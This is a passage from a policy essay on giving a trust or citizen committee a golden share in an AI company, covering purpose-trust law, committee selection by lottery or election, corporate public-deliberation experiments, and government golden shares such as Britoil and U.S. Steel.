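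Purpose trusts can be very private. South Dakota requires no filings, reports or accounts from them unless a court asks. Oregon requires the committee to send at least one report a year, but only to the trustee and the enforcer. A trust that claimed to represent the public would have to promise more disclosure in its agreement. It could publish the agreement, its accounts, and each vote with the committee's reasons, while withholding only details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

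### Who can take the trustees to court

In Delaware the enforcer can sue, and so can the settlor. If the company set up the trust, the company would be the settlor, and it could take its own controlling shareholder to court. This would be useful if the trustees were corrupt, but the company could also use lawsuits to wear down a committee that was doing its job.

By default, members of the public have no right to ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which rewrote section 3556 in 2025, gives that right to people with an interest in the trust's purpose, but the interest must be something "other than a general public interest". An employee who lost a job for reporting a dangerous model might qualify, but a parent worried about what chatbots were telling children probably would not.

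Without this restriction, anyone could sue, and trustees might spend most of their time in court, some of it against the company's competitors. In charity law, the attorney general acts on everyone's behalf. A non-charitable trust has no equivalent official, so the public could not enforce the trust even if it were meant to give them control.

Since the 2025 changes, the trust agreement can give the enforcer, or some other person, "exclusive standing", so nobody else can sue to enforce the trust. If the company picked that person, the trustees might never face a serious challenge. But the settlor can also name many enforcers, including people who are not yet born. An agreement could give the right to sue to every serving committee member, or to any 5,000 citizens who signed a petition. To discourage frivolous cases, it could let them sue only if they had first complained to the main enforcer,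 who then did nothing for 60 days.

Under the Delaware Code's *Breach of trust; equitable remedies* (2019), judges hearing a case can order trustees to do their duty, forbid a planned breach, demand accounts, void what a trustee has done, and cut trustees' pay or remove them. But this section defines a breach as a violation of a duty owed to a beneficiary, and a purpose trust may have no beneficiary. A careful trust agreement would therefore give the enforcer all the rights of a beneficiary, as Oregon's statute does.

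The timing of the case would matter more than the number of remedies. A judge could stop the trustees from voting against the committee's instructions if the case was heard before the shareholders' meeting. A year later, the court could perhaps undo the vote, but it could not recall a model that a new board had published for anyone to download. Damages would not help much either, because the trust would have lost no money. The court could also appoint a "special fiduciary" to take over the share during a dispute, which might give one person the deciding vote in an AI company for weeks or months.

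### Other ways to hold the share

A charitable trust would solve part of the enforcement problem. It can last for ever, and the attorney general can sue its trustees without their permission or the trust's money. Oregon's attorney general already had a beneficiary's rights in charitable trusts when the Oregon Legislature (2019) gave the same rights to the enforcer of a stewardship trust. But a trust that exists to steer a profit-making company might have trouble proving that its purpose was charitable. Relying on the attorney general would also bring government into enforcement, although the committee was supposed to limit government involvement. In most states the attorney general is an elected politician with a busy office, who might have a view on whether the local AI industry should grow faster.

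A nonprofit foundation organised as a corporation is a legal person, so it can own the share without a trustee. Its directors usually choose their successors, and the attorney general oversees it if it is charitable. This is simpler than a purpose trust, and Thomas's veto-share model also relies on a foundation. But US tax law generally penalises a private foundation that, together with its insiders, holds more than 20 per cent of a company's voting power. A golden share with a floating majority would far exceed that limit. Most public charities, which raise money from many donors, are exempt, but they would still need a way to bind their boards to the committee's decisions.

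The Dutch *stichting*, another kind of foundation, is a legal person with a stated purpose and a board but no members or owners, and it can last indefinitely. Dutch companies often place voting shares in one to keep control stable. An interested party or the public prosecutor can ask a court to dismiss a board member who neglects their duties, which is broader supervision than a Delaware purpose trust has by default. A Delaware company could issue its golden share to a stichting, but Dutch courts would then supervise the shareholder while Delaware courts supervised the company. For an American AI company, a purpose trust avoids that complication and the 20 per cent limit, but whoever sets up the trust must arrange for its enforcement.

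### The dilemma of permanence

In 1882 an English judge cancelled the part of Anna Maria Burdett's will that told her trustees to keep her house boarded up for twenty years. He called the property "useless". A golden share could also become useless. The company might stop making AI, or a regulator might take over the committee's decisions. The risk that the purpose clause was meant to address might turn out to be small, while another became urgent.

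Delaware courts cannot replace a purpose merely because it is out of date. If the purpose fails altogether, the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) requires the court to modify or end the trust and use its property consistently with the original aims. The trust agreement can override this. It should name a successor trust with a similar purpose, and the company's charter should recognise that successor. Otherwise, any clause that cancels the share's votes on transfer would apply when the successor receives the share. The share should not return to the company, because the company would then benefit if the trust failed.

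People could be allowed to amend the trust, but anyone who can amend it can also weaken it. Oregon's default rule requires every committee member and every enforcer to agree to a change. With a committee of three and one enforcer, four people could abolish the trust. On a committee of 100, a single member could block a change that everyone else wanted. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of supporting a sensible amendment, a committee of three would be unanimous about 97 per cent of the time, and a committee of 100 only about 37 per cent of the time.

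In Delaware, people can also change a trust's purpose by agreement, without a court ruling that the old one has failed. Since 2025, every serving enforcer must consent, or not object, unless the agreement provides otherwise. This is one more reason to keep the company from choosing the enforcer.

Trustees can also change a trust's administrative rules through a merger. Delaware lets them merge one trust into another, and since July 2026 they have been able to choose which of the two agreements governs the result. Morris Nichols describes how a trustee can create an empty trust with new administrative rules, merge it into the old one, and run the old trust under the new rules. The merger must not materially change any beneficiary's interest in the trust's income or property, but this does little to protect a trust without beneficiaries. Trustees would still owe a duty to the purpose, but they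 might argue that the rules for instructing them were only administrative and so could be changed this way. The trust agreement should forbid such mergers unless the committee and the enforcer both consent.

A better design would make some parts of the agreement easier to change than others. A simple majority of the committee could change meeting dates or pay, while a change to the purpose could require two-thirds of the present committee, two-thirds of the next one, and the enforcer's consent. A company that wanted to change the purpose would then have to persuade two committees instead of one. The delay would help only if the second committee were made up of new people and the company played no part in choosing them. At Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

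For a veto share, capture seems a worse danger than obsolescence, because a captured veto lets the company claim public approval for whatever it wants to do, while an outdated one is mostly a nuisance. The choice is harder for a share with a floating majority, because trustees with an obsolete purpose could keep choosing the whole board. If the committees served two years each, correcting that purpose could take more than two years, which is a long time for an AI company.

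## Who would sit on the committee, and how would they be chosen?

Existing trusts and foundations have filled similar posts by appointment, rather than by the lottery or stakeholder election that Seger and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. At Yandex, a Russian technology company, a foundation held the golden share, and universities and other institutions appointed most of the foundation's board.

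| Method | Legitimacy | Competence | Independence | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (sortition) | Everyone has a similar chance of serving, but nobody votes for the members | Ordinary, so training and advice matter a lot | High, because members owe their seats to nobody | Strong before the draw; weaker afterwards, when new members rely on staff and briefings |
| Election by stakeholders | High if most of the people affected can vote and do | Voters may choose qualified people or merely famous ones | Members depend on whoever organises and pays for campaigns | Weak if turnout is low |
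| Appointment by public bodies | Only as high as that of the bodies | Usually high | Members may want to please whoever can reappoint them | Weak if one government controls the appointing bodies |
| Choice by sitting members | Low, because the public has no part in it | Usually high | High towards outsiders, but members may pick their friends | Strong against a sudden takeover, weak against slow drift |

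Facebook's experience with user votes is a discouraging precedent for having the public elect the committee. In 2009 the company let users vote on its policies and announced that the result would count only if 30 per cent of them took part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), 0.32 per cent of roughly 200 million users voted. About three-quarters of those who voted backed the company's newer policy, and Facebook waived the threshold.

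In 2012 Facebook users voted on more changes, which DW reported would affect their right to vote on future ones. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) announced that 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88 per cent) wanted to keep the old rules. Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, and this time the company applied its turnout threshold, so the result was only advisory. Researchers quoted in IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had already called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre".

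Low turnout also makes an election easy to capture. In Facebook's 2012 vote, an organised group of 700,000 people, out of a billion users, could have outvoted everyone who took part. Facebook had an advantage over any critic because it could email every user.

Nobody can campaign for a seat that is filled by lottery. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a citizens' assembly. The organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, stratified by characteristics such as age, gender and social class. The 30 to 200 members study the subject and discuss it before they make recommendations. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) cites an OECD report that documented hundreds of these assemblies and similar bodies around the world.

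### How large a random committee must be

A lottery represents the public only on average, and a small committee can be a long way from the average. If a group makes up a fraction *q* of the population, the chance that a random committee of *n* people includes nobody from it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

A randomly selected committee of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population. With 50 seats, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. The committee needs 29 seats for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person from the group, and the other members could still outvote that person every time.

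Random selection can also give a minority view a majority on the committee. If the public split 60 to 40 over whether to replace an AI company's board, the minority view would have about a 23 per cent chance of a majority on a committee of 13, and about a 2 per cent chance on one of 101. Requiring two separately drawn committees of 13 to agree would cut the chance of a decision against the public's wishes to about 5 per cent.

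Stratification fixes part of this problem. If organisers reserve 5 of 50 seats for a group that is 10 per cent of the population, every committee will include members of that group. But organisers can reserve seats only for characteristics they can measure, and not for many at once. Four age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and four regions make 128 combinations, far more than the 50 seats. Organisers therefore usually balance each characteristic separately, so they might find that all their young members are graduates.

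Demographic quotas do little to make a committee's balance of opinion match the public's. Suppose that 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men hold a view, so that 40 per cent of the public hold it. If 13 members are drawn at random without quotas, there is a 23 per cent chance that most of them will hold the view. Reserving six seats for each sex and tossing a coin to decide which sex gets the last one lowers that chance only to about 21 per cent.

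### The people who say no

Stratification also can't correct for people who refuse to serve, unless they differ from the others only in ways that the organisers measured. Meta has held several large "community forums" on its technology, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full figures for one of them. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third of them (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 13 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone who was interested.

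These people had already volunteered for YouGov's online panels, and Meta's forum lasted one weekend. A two-year term on a committee that could dismiss the board of an AI company would probably put off many more.

Refusals matter most when they are related to people's opinions. Suppose again that 40 per cent of the public hold a view, but are twice as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. They then make up 57 per cent of the volunteers, and a larger committee makes the problem worse.

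| Members | Chance of a majority if everyone is equally likely to accept | Chance if people with the view are twice as likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 23% | 70% |
| 51 | 7% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 93% |

There is some evidence of this bias in AI projects. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave.

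Chang and colleagues compared their participants with a control group of 1,108 people who only filled in surveys, and found that the two groups held mostly similar opinions beforehand, except in Germany, where they differed on 13 of 36 proposals. But the control group also came from people who had said they were interested, so the comparison cannot show whether people who declined thought differently. The researchers could at least weight the answers by age, sex and education, which is not possible in a committee that gives each member one vote.

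Good pay, a right to time off work and help with childcare would persuade more people to serve. Organisers could also ask everyone they invite what they think of AI, and then stratify the draw by the answers. This would correct the bias directly, but people might argue about how to word the question, and volunteers could lie to improve their chances. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) belongs to a mathematical literature that partly deals with such manipulation. Members who drop out later can also unbalance the committee. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to choose substitutes who would keep an assembly balanced.

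### What the experiments found

Meta's largest forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, involved over 6,000 people from 32 countries. Ovadya reports in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI* that 82 per cent of them would recommend the format for the company's future decisions. Participants may have been inclined to approve of the forum after spending many hours at it, but it showed that a company can organise a discussion in 19 languages.

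Chang and colleagues studied a 2023 forum on chatbots. Participants read briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked, discussed 38 proposals in small video groups, and questioned panels of experts with competing views. They rated the proposals before and after deliberating. The views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together. The proportion who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, including from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain.

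Meta held another forum in 2024, with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In November 2025 it joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it.

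Anthropic's experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), was closer to a poll than a meeting. It recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

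The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything a chatbot could not do, which left 275 statements. A standard algorithm sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 99 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores about 0.50. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

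In one experiment, a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, stresses that the two sets of principles overlapped by only about half.

The method would not transfer easily to a committee with a golden share, because it selects statements that both groups like, while a vote to replace a board may have to settle a question on which they disagree. Huang and colleagues also made many choices that affected the result, and they acknowledge that some were subjective. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote the first 21 statements, and decided which others to delete or reword. A committee would need its own staff to make such choices, because a company that controlled those choices could influence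 the result without overruling anyone.

OpenAI's own study left even more to the company. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply its rulebook, the Model Spec, and found about 80 per cent agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political and sexual content and about how to criticise conspiracy theories. OpenAI staff then decided which changes to adopt, and did not show the final proposals to the participants. The participants also never met, so the 80 per cent figure reflects agreement with first reactions more than with considered judgments.

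None of these exercises bound a company.

| Exercise | Participants | What the company had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's virtual reality forum, 2022 | Over 6,000 in 32 countries | Nothing | Added an automatic muting tool, which it credits partly to the forum |
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Consider the report and respond | Agreed to join a discussion of the results |
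| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Nothing | Added one principle to Claude's training |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | Over 1,000 in 19 countries | Nothing | Adopted some changes, postponed or rejected others |
| Industry forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Nothing | Called it "public consultation" |

Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) said in advance that the virtual reality forum's recommendations would be non-binding. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", a stronger promise than Meta's that still leaves every decision to the company. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the principle that Anthropic adopted is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Adopting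 this worthwhile principle didn't require Anthropic to give up revenue or delay a product. A committee with a golden share would matter most when its decisions cost the company money, and no company has yet tested a randomly chosen group with such a decision.

### Which public?

All these methods need a list of people to choose from, and the list may matter more than the method. Before the discussions in Meta's 2023 forum, 78 per cent of Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. A Brazilian committee and an American one could therefore follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions.

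An AI company could easily contact its own users, but they are not typical of the people its products affect. In the 2023 forum, American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to support letting people use chatbots in any way they liked, including for romantic relationships. A committee of users would also exclude non-users harmed by chatbots, such as people defrauded by criminals who used them.

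Employees would know things about the company that no other group does, and they would be hard to mislead about what happens inside it. But many AI workers own shares in their employer, so a decision that protected the public could cost them a lot of money. Reserving a few seats for employees would give the committee their knowledge without giving them control.

A national committee would be the simplest to run. Organisers could use address lists, everyone could meet in person, and one country's courts could protect members from threats. But AI companies affect people everywhere. Abiri complains that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model that operates in dozens of countries. An American committee would be far more representative than that team, but would still leave out about 96 per cent of the world's population.

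In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. A 100-member assembly proportional to world population would have about 35 members living in India or China and 4 in the United States. American investors and politicians would probably object to giving it control of an American company. Some members might also endanger themselves by voting against their government's wishes.

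Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for public discussion on the principle that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it. If the trust's purpose is to prevent mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI, that principle covers everyone on Earth. A practical compromise would be to choose the first members by national lottery and commit the trust to adding seats for other countries on a fixed timetable. The timetable would have to be in the trust agreement, because the first members would have little reason to give up their majority later.

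### Could ordinary people do the job?

Sceptics doubt that people chosen at random could judge, for example, whether a safety test shows that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The experiments do little to settle this, because they were mostly about values, such as how humanlike a chatbot should be. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run a Meta pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, found that some participants struggled to tell false claims from misleading content that contained no falsehoods. Groups in different countries still agreed on the best policy options. This suggests that ordinary people may be better at choosing aims than at assessing evidence, though one small pilot is weak evidence.

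A recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, was closer in size to the committee that Seger and colleagues imagine. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, more than 1,000 hours in total. They approved 35 of over 50 proposed recommendations, so they were evidently able to reject proposals. But 25 hours each would not be enough to learn how to supervise an AI company.

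Defenders of lotteries would therefore pay members for a longer term. Paying 50 people $400 a day for 40 days a year would cost $800,000, which would fit within the $2 million budget suggested earlier for the whole trust. Members could hire their own staff and consult independent experts who disagreed with each other. Their main task would be to decide how much risk was acceptable and whether the directors were staying within that limit. They would not need to run safety tests themselves, just as jurors do not need to analyse DNA.

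Secrecy is a harder problem, because a committee could not supervise an AI company well without learning about unreleased models and security weaknesses, and each additional member might reveal them. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a given year, a committee of 9 would have about a 9 per cent chance of a leak, and a committee of 100 about 63 per cent. However, if members were chosen at random, the larger committee would be likely to represent the public more accurately.

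The third worry is manipulation. Whoever writes the briefing materials and chooses the experts can influence members without bribing or threatening them. Favourable views of AI became more common during Meta's 2023 forum, but participants may have learned something or the event may have presented AI in a flattering light. A control group can help show that the event caused the change, but not which explanation is right. Software can also influence members. Stanford's online platform moderated the discussions in Meta's forums, and OpenAI reports that some participants in its grant projects were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy. A committee should not rely on the company's own model to summarise the evidence about that company.

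Opinions can also change for no lasting reason. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that views shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next. A committee could guard against this by voting twice, a few weeks apart, before replacing a board, though the delay might be dangerous in an emergency.

### A large jury and a small board

Combining a lottery with expert appointments would ease the conflict between representation and secrecy. Seger and colleagues list an oversight board as an alternative to the golden share. Officials such as state governors could nominate candidates for this board, and a randomly drawn body could choose among them. The researchers call this "perhaps a more palatable option" than putting randomly chosen citizens on the board.

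For a golden share, each of the 50 US governors could nominate two people, who must have no financial ties to the company. A jury of 101 citizens would spend several weekends studying the company's record and interviewing the candidates, then elect nine of them to the committee. The nine would serve for two years, see confidential information, and direct how the trustee votes the share. A new jury would then decide whether to keep them.

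The jury of 101 would be large enough to make an unrepresentative sample unlikely, and it would not need to know the company's secrets. Since it would exist for only a few weeks, lobbyists would have little time to win over its members. The nine committee members would have time to become competent, and they would know that they had to explain themselves to jurors they could not choose.

Nominations are the weak point, because the jury can elect only people on the list. If most governors owed favours to the industry, or belonged to a party that wanted fewer restrictions on AI, the jury might be choosing among a hundred candidates with similar views. It would be safer to divide the nominations among governors, universities, consumer groups and trade unions, and to let anyone with enough public signatures join the list.

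Seger and colleagues also suggest that two or three board members could commit to following the result of an opinion poll or citizens' assembly when they vote. If three members of a committee of nine did this, the public's choice would win unless at least five of the other six, the experts, opposed it. The experts could therefore still overrule an impulsive public.

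## What have governments done with golden shares?

The British government began using golden shares, which it called "special shares", in the 1980s as it sold state-owned companies to private investors. Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, lists twelve companies that had one, including British Telecom, Rolls-Royce and BAA, which ran Heathrow airport. Many were veto shares that stopped any one investor from building up a large holding. Ministers allowed takeovers of two of the twelve companies, Britoil and Jaguar.

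### Britoil and Jaguar

Britoil was a North Sea oil producer based in Glasgow. Besides a veto, its special share gave the government the power to replace the whole board. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the share would be "the most formidable deterrent" to an unacceptable buyer. BP, a much larger oil company, bid for Britoil anyway. In January 1988 the prime minister wrote to the leader of the opposition that the government intended to use the share (Thatcher, 1988).

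Six weeks later BP owned about 80 per cent of Britoil's ordinary shares, and Lawson, by now Chancellor, announced a deal instead. According to Hansard (1988), BP promised to spend at least £300 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, to run its British North Sea business from Glasgow, and to keep the total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen from falling. In return, the government would not use its golden share as long as BP kept its promises.

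Lawson argued that the share had kept Britoil independent for over five years and had then secured public commitments from BP in return for the takeover. That is a fair defence, although the commitments may have been modest. Alex Salmond, a Scottish Nationalist MP, pointed out that the two companies had together spent more on exploration in 1985. Lawson replied that oil prices had collapsed since then.

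But ministers had also told Parliament that the share would protect Britoil's independence. When they gave up that independence, MPs could only complain. If a purpose trust had held the share to keep Britoil independent, an enforcer could have asked a court to stop the trustees from making the same bargain.

The carmaker Jaguar had a simpler veto share. No investor could own more than 15 per cent of the company, and shareholders could not change that rule without the government's consent. The veto was due to lapse at the end of 1990. In October 1989, with Ford and General Motors both interested, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced he would consent to a change if 75 per cent of the shareholders' votes were in favour. Ford bought Jaguar soon afterwards.

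According to Hansard (1989), Ridley said nobody had asked him to give up the veto. He refused to trade it for promises about jobs or research, partly because a buyer could wait fourteen months until it expired. An expiry date therefore weakens a veto well before the date arrives, which is one reason to prefer a perpetual holder. Dave Nellist, a Labour MP, asked why Ridley did not give the share to Jaguar's workers and let them decide on any merger. Ridley answered only that the unions had wanted an end to the uncertainty.

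The government paid little attention to many of its other shares. It still owned fourteen when the European Commission began to challenge them, but The Independent reported that the Treasury had trouble remembering the number.

Britain has since returned to golden shares. In 2024 the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský agreed to buy Royal Mail's parent company for £3.6 billion, and the government obtained a golden share as part of the deal. Royal Mail needs the government's approval for certain changes of ownership and for moving its headquarters or tax residence abroad. The share gives ministers no say over late deliveries, which Ofcom, the postal regulator, oversees. As with Jaguar, the government can influence who owns the company and where it is based, but has little control over its performance.

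### The European legal test

European Union law forbids most restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. A golden share can break this rule even if it applies equally to foreign and domestic investors, because people may be reluctant to invest in a company if a minister can block their purchase or overrule its managers. The European Commission took several governments to the EU's highest court over such powers.

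| Case | What the government could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Limit foreign holdings in privatised companies; approve or refuse any holding above 10 per cent | Unlawful, because it discriminated against foreigners and the state's financial interests were no excuse |
| France, 2002 | Approve or refuse large holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine; block the sale of four subsidiaries | Unlawful, because the aim was legitimate but the power was too vague |
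| Belgium, 2002 | Block the sale of gas pipelines and other strategic assets; annul board decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Lawful |
| United Kingdom, 2003 | Enforce a 15 per cent limit on holdings in BAA; block the sale of its main airports | Unlawful |
| Germany, 2007 | Appoint members of Volkswagen's supervisory board, under a law that also capped each shareholder's votes at 20 per cent and required majorities of more than 80 per cent for major decisions | Unlawful, because Germany did not show that these rules were necessary |

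According to the Court of Justice's summary of the 2002 rulings, a government may keep a special power over a company only if the power serves an important public interest and no less restrictive measure would work. The power must also depend on objective criteria that the company knows in advance, and the company must be able to challenge the government's decisions.

In *Commission v France* (2002), France argued that it might have to requisition Elf's foreign crude in an oil crisis, and could do so only if the company's head office stayed in France. The Court of Justice accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim. But the decree, as quoted in the judgment, did not say when the minister would refuse a purchase, so investors could not predict the decision.

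Belgium's golden share survived a challenge at the Court of Justice because the minister could intervene only in particular decisions and had to act quickly. *Commission v Belgium* (2002) explains that the companies could sell a pipeline without permission but had to notify the minister, who then had 21 days to object. Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with energy policy, they had four working days to refer it to the minister, who had eight more to annul it. Otherwise the decision became final. The minister had to give reasons, and the company could appeal to Belgium's highest administrative court.

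The Commission had objected that a right to block a pipeline sale could not guarantee that anyone would buy enough gas. Vetoes usually have this limitation, and the judges did not think it made Belgium's share unlawful. The Belgian government had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used the share's powers.

Britain tried a different defence in the BAA case and lost. It argued that the share was an ordinary product of company law, which any shareholder could have agreed with the company. It did not try to show that the share served an important public interest, although Law Gazette's *Golden shares* suggested that this argument might still work for other companies. In 2006 the court also ruled against Dutch special shares written into two companies' articles. A government therefore cannot avoid the test by putting its powers in a company's articles instead of a statute.

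A government can keep influence over a company even after losing in court. After the Volkswagen ruling, Germany repealed the cap on votes and the right to appoint board members, but kept the rule that major decisions need more than 80 per cent of the votes. Lower Saxony, the state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, held about 20 per cent, so it could still block those decisions. In 2013 the court accepted that Germany had done enough to comply with the ruling.

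A European government that held a permanent majority of votes on every subject in an AI company would probably fail the test. The capital rules are aimed mainly at states, so a trust that a company set up voluntarily would be in a stronger position. If a government forced the company to set up the trust, investors could argue that the trust was really a state measure. Either way, the committee could set short deadlines and give written reasons, as Belgium did, so that the company would not have to wait months to learn whether it could go ahead with a decision.

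### How the United States obtained a share in U.S. Steel

The Japanese company Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. The purchase needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, but President Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the purchase in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which included a golden share (Cooley, Carone and Liu, *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, 2025).

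Cooley and colleagues, lawyers at Weil, believe that no president had ever reopened a closed review in this way, and that CFIUS had never required a perpetual golden share. According to The Daily Upside, Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but officials refused. Nippon had little room to bargain because it could not buy the company without Trump's approval. A president could use the same kind of review to demand a share in an AI company that wanted foreign money.

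The government holds one share of "Class G" preferred stock. It can appoint one director, and the company needs written consent for the decisions in the table below. Most rows come from the June 2025 charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) quotes at length, and the last two come from the company's summary of the agreement.

| Subject | What needs consent |
|---|---|
| Charter | Almost any amendment |
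| Identity | Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or moving its legal home outside the United States |
| Investment | Reducing, waiving or delaying the spending that Nippon promised |
| Plants | Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except temporarily or in an emergency outside the company's control |
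| Trade | Failing to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions |
| Acquisitions | Buying a significant American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers |
| Prices | Letting average spot prices over six months fall below 85 per cent of a benchmark average |
| Jobs | Moving production or jobs outside the United States |
| Other business | Certain decisions on labour and on buying supplies abroad |

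This is a veto share, with a partial exception for trade. The company needs the government's consent to ignore its trade recommendations, so the government can in effect give it orders on that subject. The charter also avoids two weaknesses common in veto shares. The company cannot use a merger to avoid the consent requirement, because the clause covers anything done "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". Any listed act taken without consent is void, so the government does not have to prove a financial loss.

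### Who holds the share

US Steel's charter names Donald Trump. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told journalists that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), but the text of the charter does not support this.

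In November 2025, Trump named William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce official, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Each man keeps his role while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The company had described the board seat as one for an "independent director". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he works for the government.

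### The Illinois plant

The government first used its power less than three months after the deal closed. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works in southern Illinois. It had already idled the plant's two blast furnaces, in 2019 and 2023. It promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers and not to lay any off.

On 19 September the company reversed its decision. The Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had warned the company that Trump would use the golden share. The company would not discuss the warning and said only that it had "found a solution".

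The charter may not have covered the plan. A plant that keeps its workers but processes no steel is arguably idle, but the charter allows temporary idling, and U.S. Steel maintained that it was complying with the agreement. Nobody had to settle this, because the government got its way by threatening a veto. Vetoes often work this way, which makes them hard to study. The government did not cast a vote or give formal reasons, and the public would not have learned of the threat if officials and journalists had kept quiet.

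U. S. Steel (2025) announced in December that it would restart one of the furnaces, and by the following March the plant was producing steel again, with about 400 new employees. U. S. Steel (2026) credited customer demand for the restart. If demand was the only reason, the government may have stopped the company from running down a plant it would soon need. The company may also have been eager to please an administration with a veto over its plans. The plant's protection ends in June 2027, and what the company does after that will be better evidence of its motives.

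U.S. Steel has since also pledged up to $2.5 billion to upgrade its Pennsylvania plants, including a new mill to replace one that is 87 years old (Dufalla, 2026). The money is part of the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. Nippon made that promise to win approval for the purchase, and the golden share makes it harder to break.

The share also affected the company's pay talks with the United Steelworkers union in 2026. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, says in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) that the veto gave the union some job protection before bargaining began. But he also calls it "a wild card" in the hands of a president who does not consistently support unions. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argues that the share put Trump in a difficult position, because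 a president who can veto plant closures cannot easily disclaim responsibility for a steel strike.

The share did not deal with one of the union's main fears, that Nippon would move work to non-union plants in the United States, so the union had to bargain over that separately. In November it reached an agreement under which the company will invest $4.5 billion in plants with union workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

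### China's special management shares

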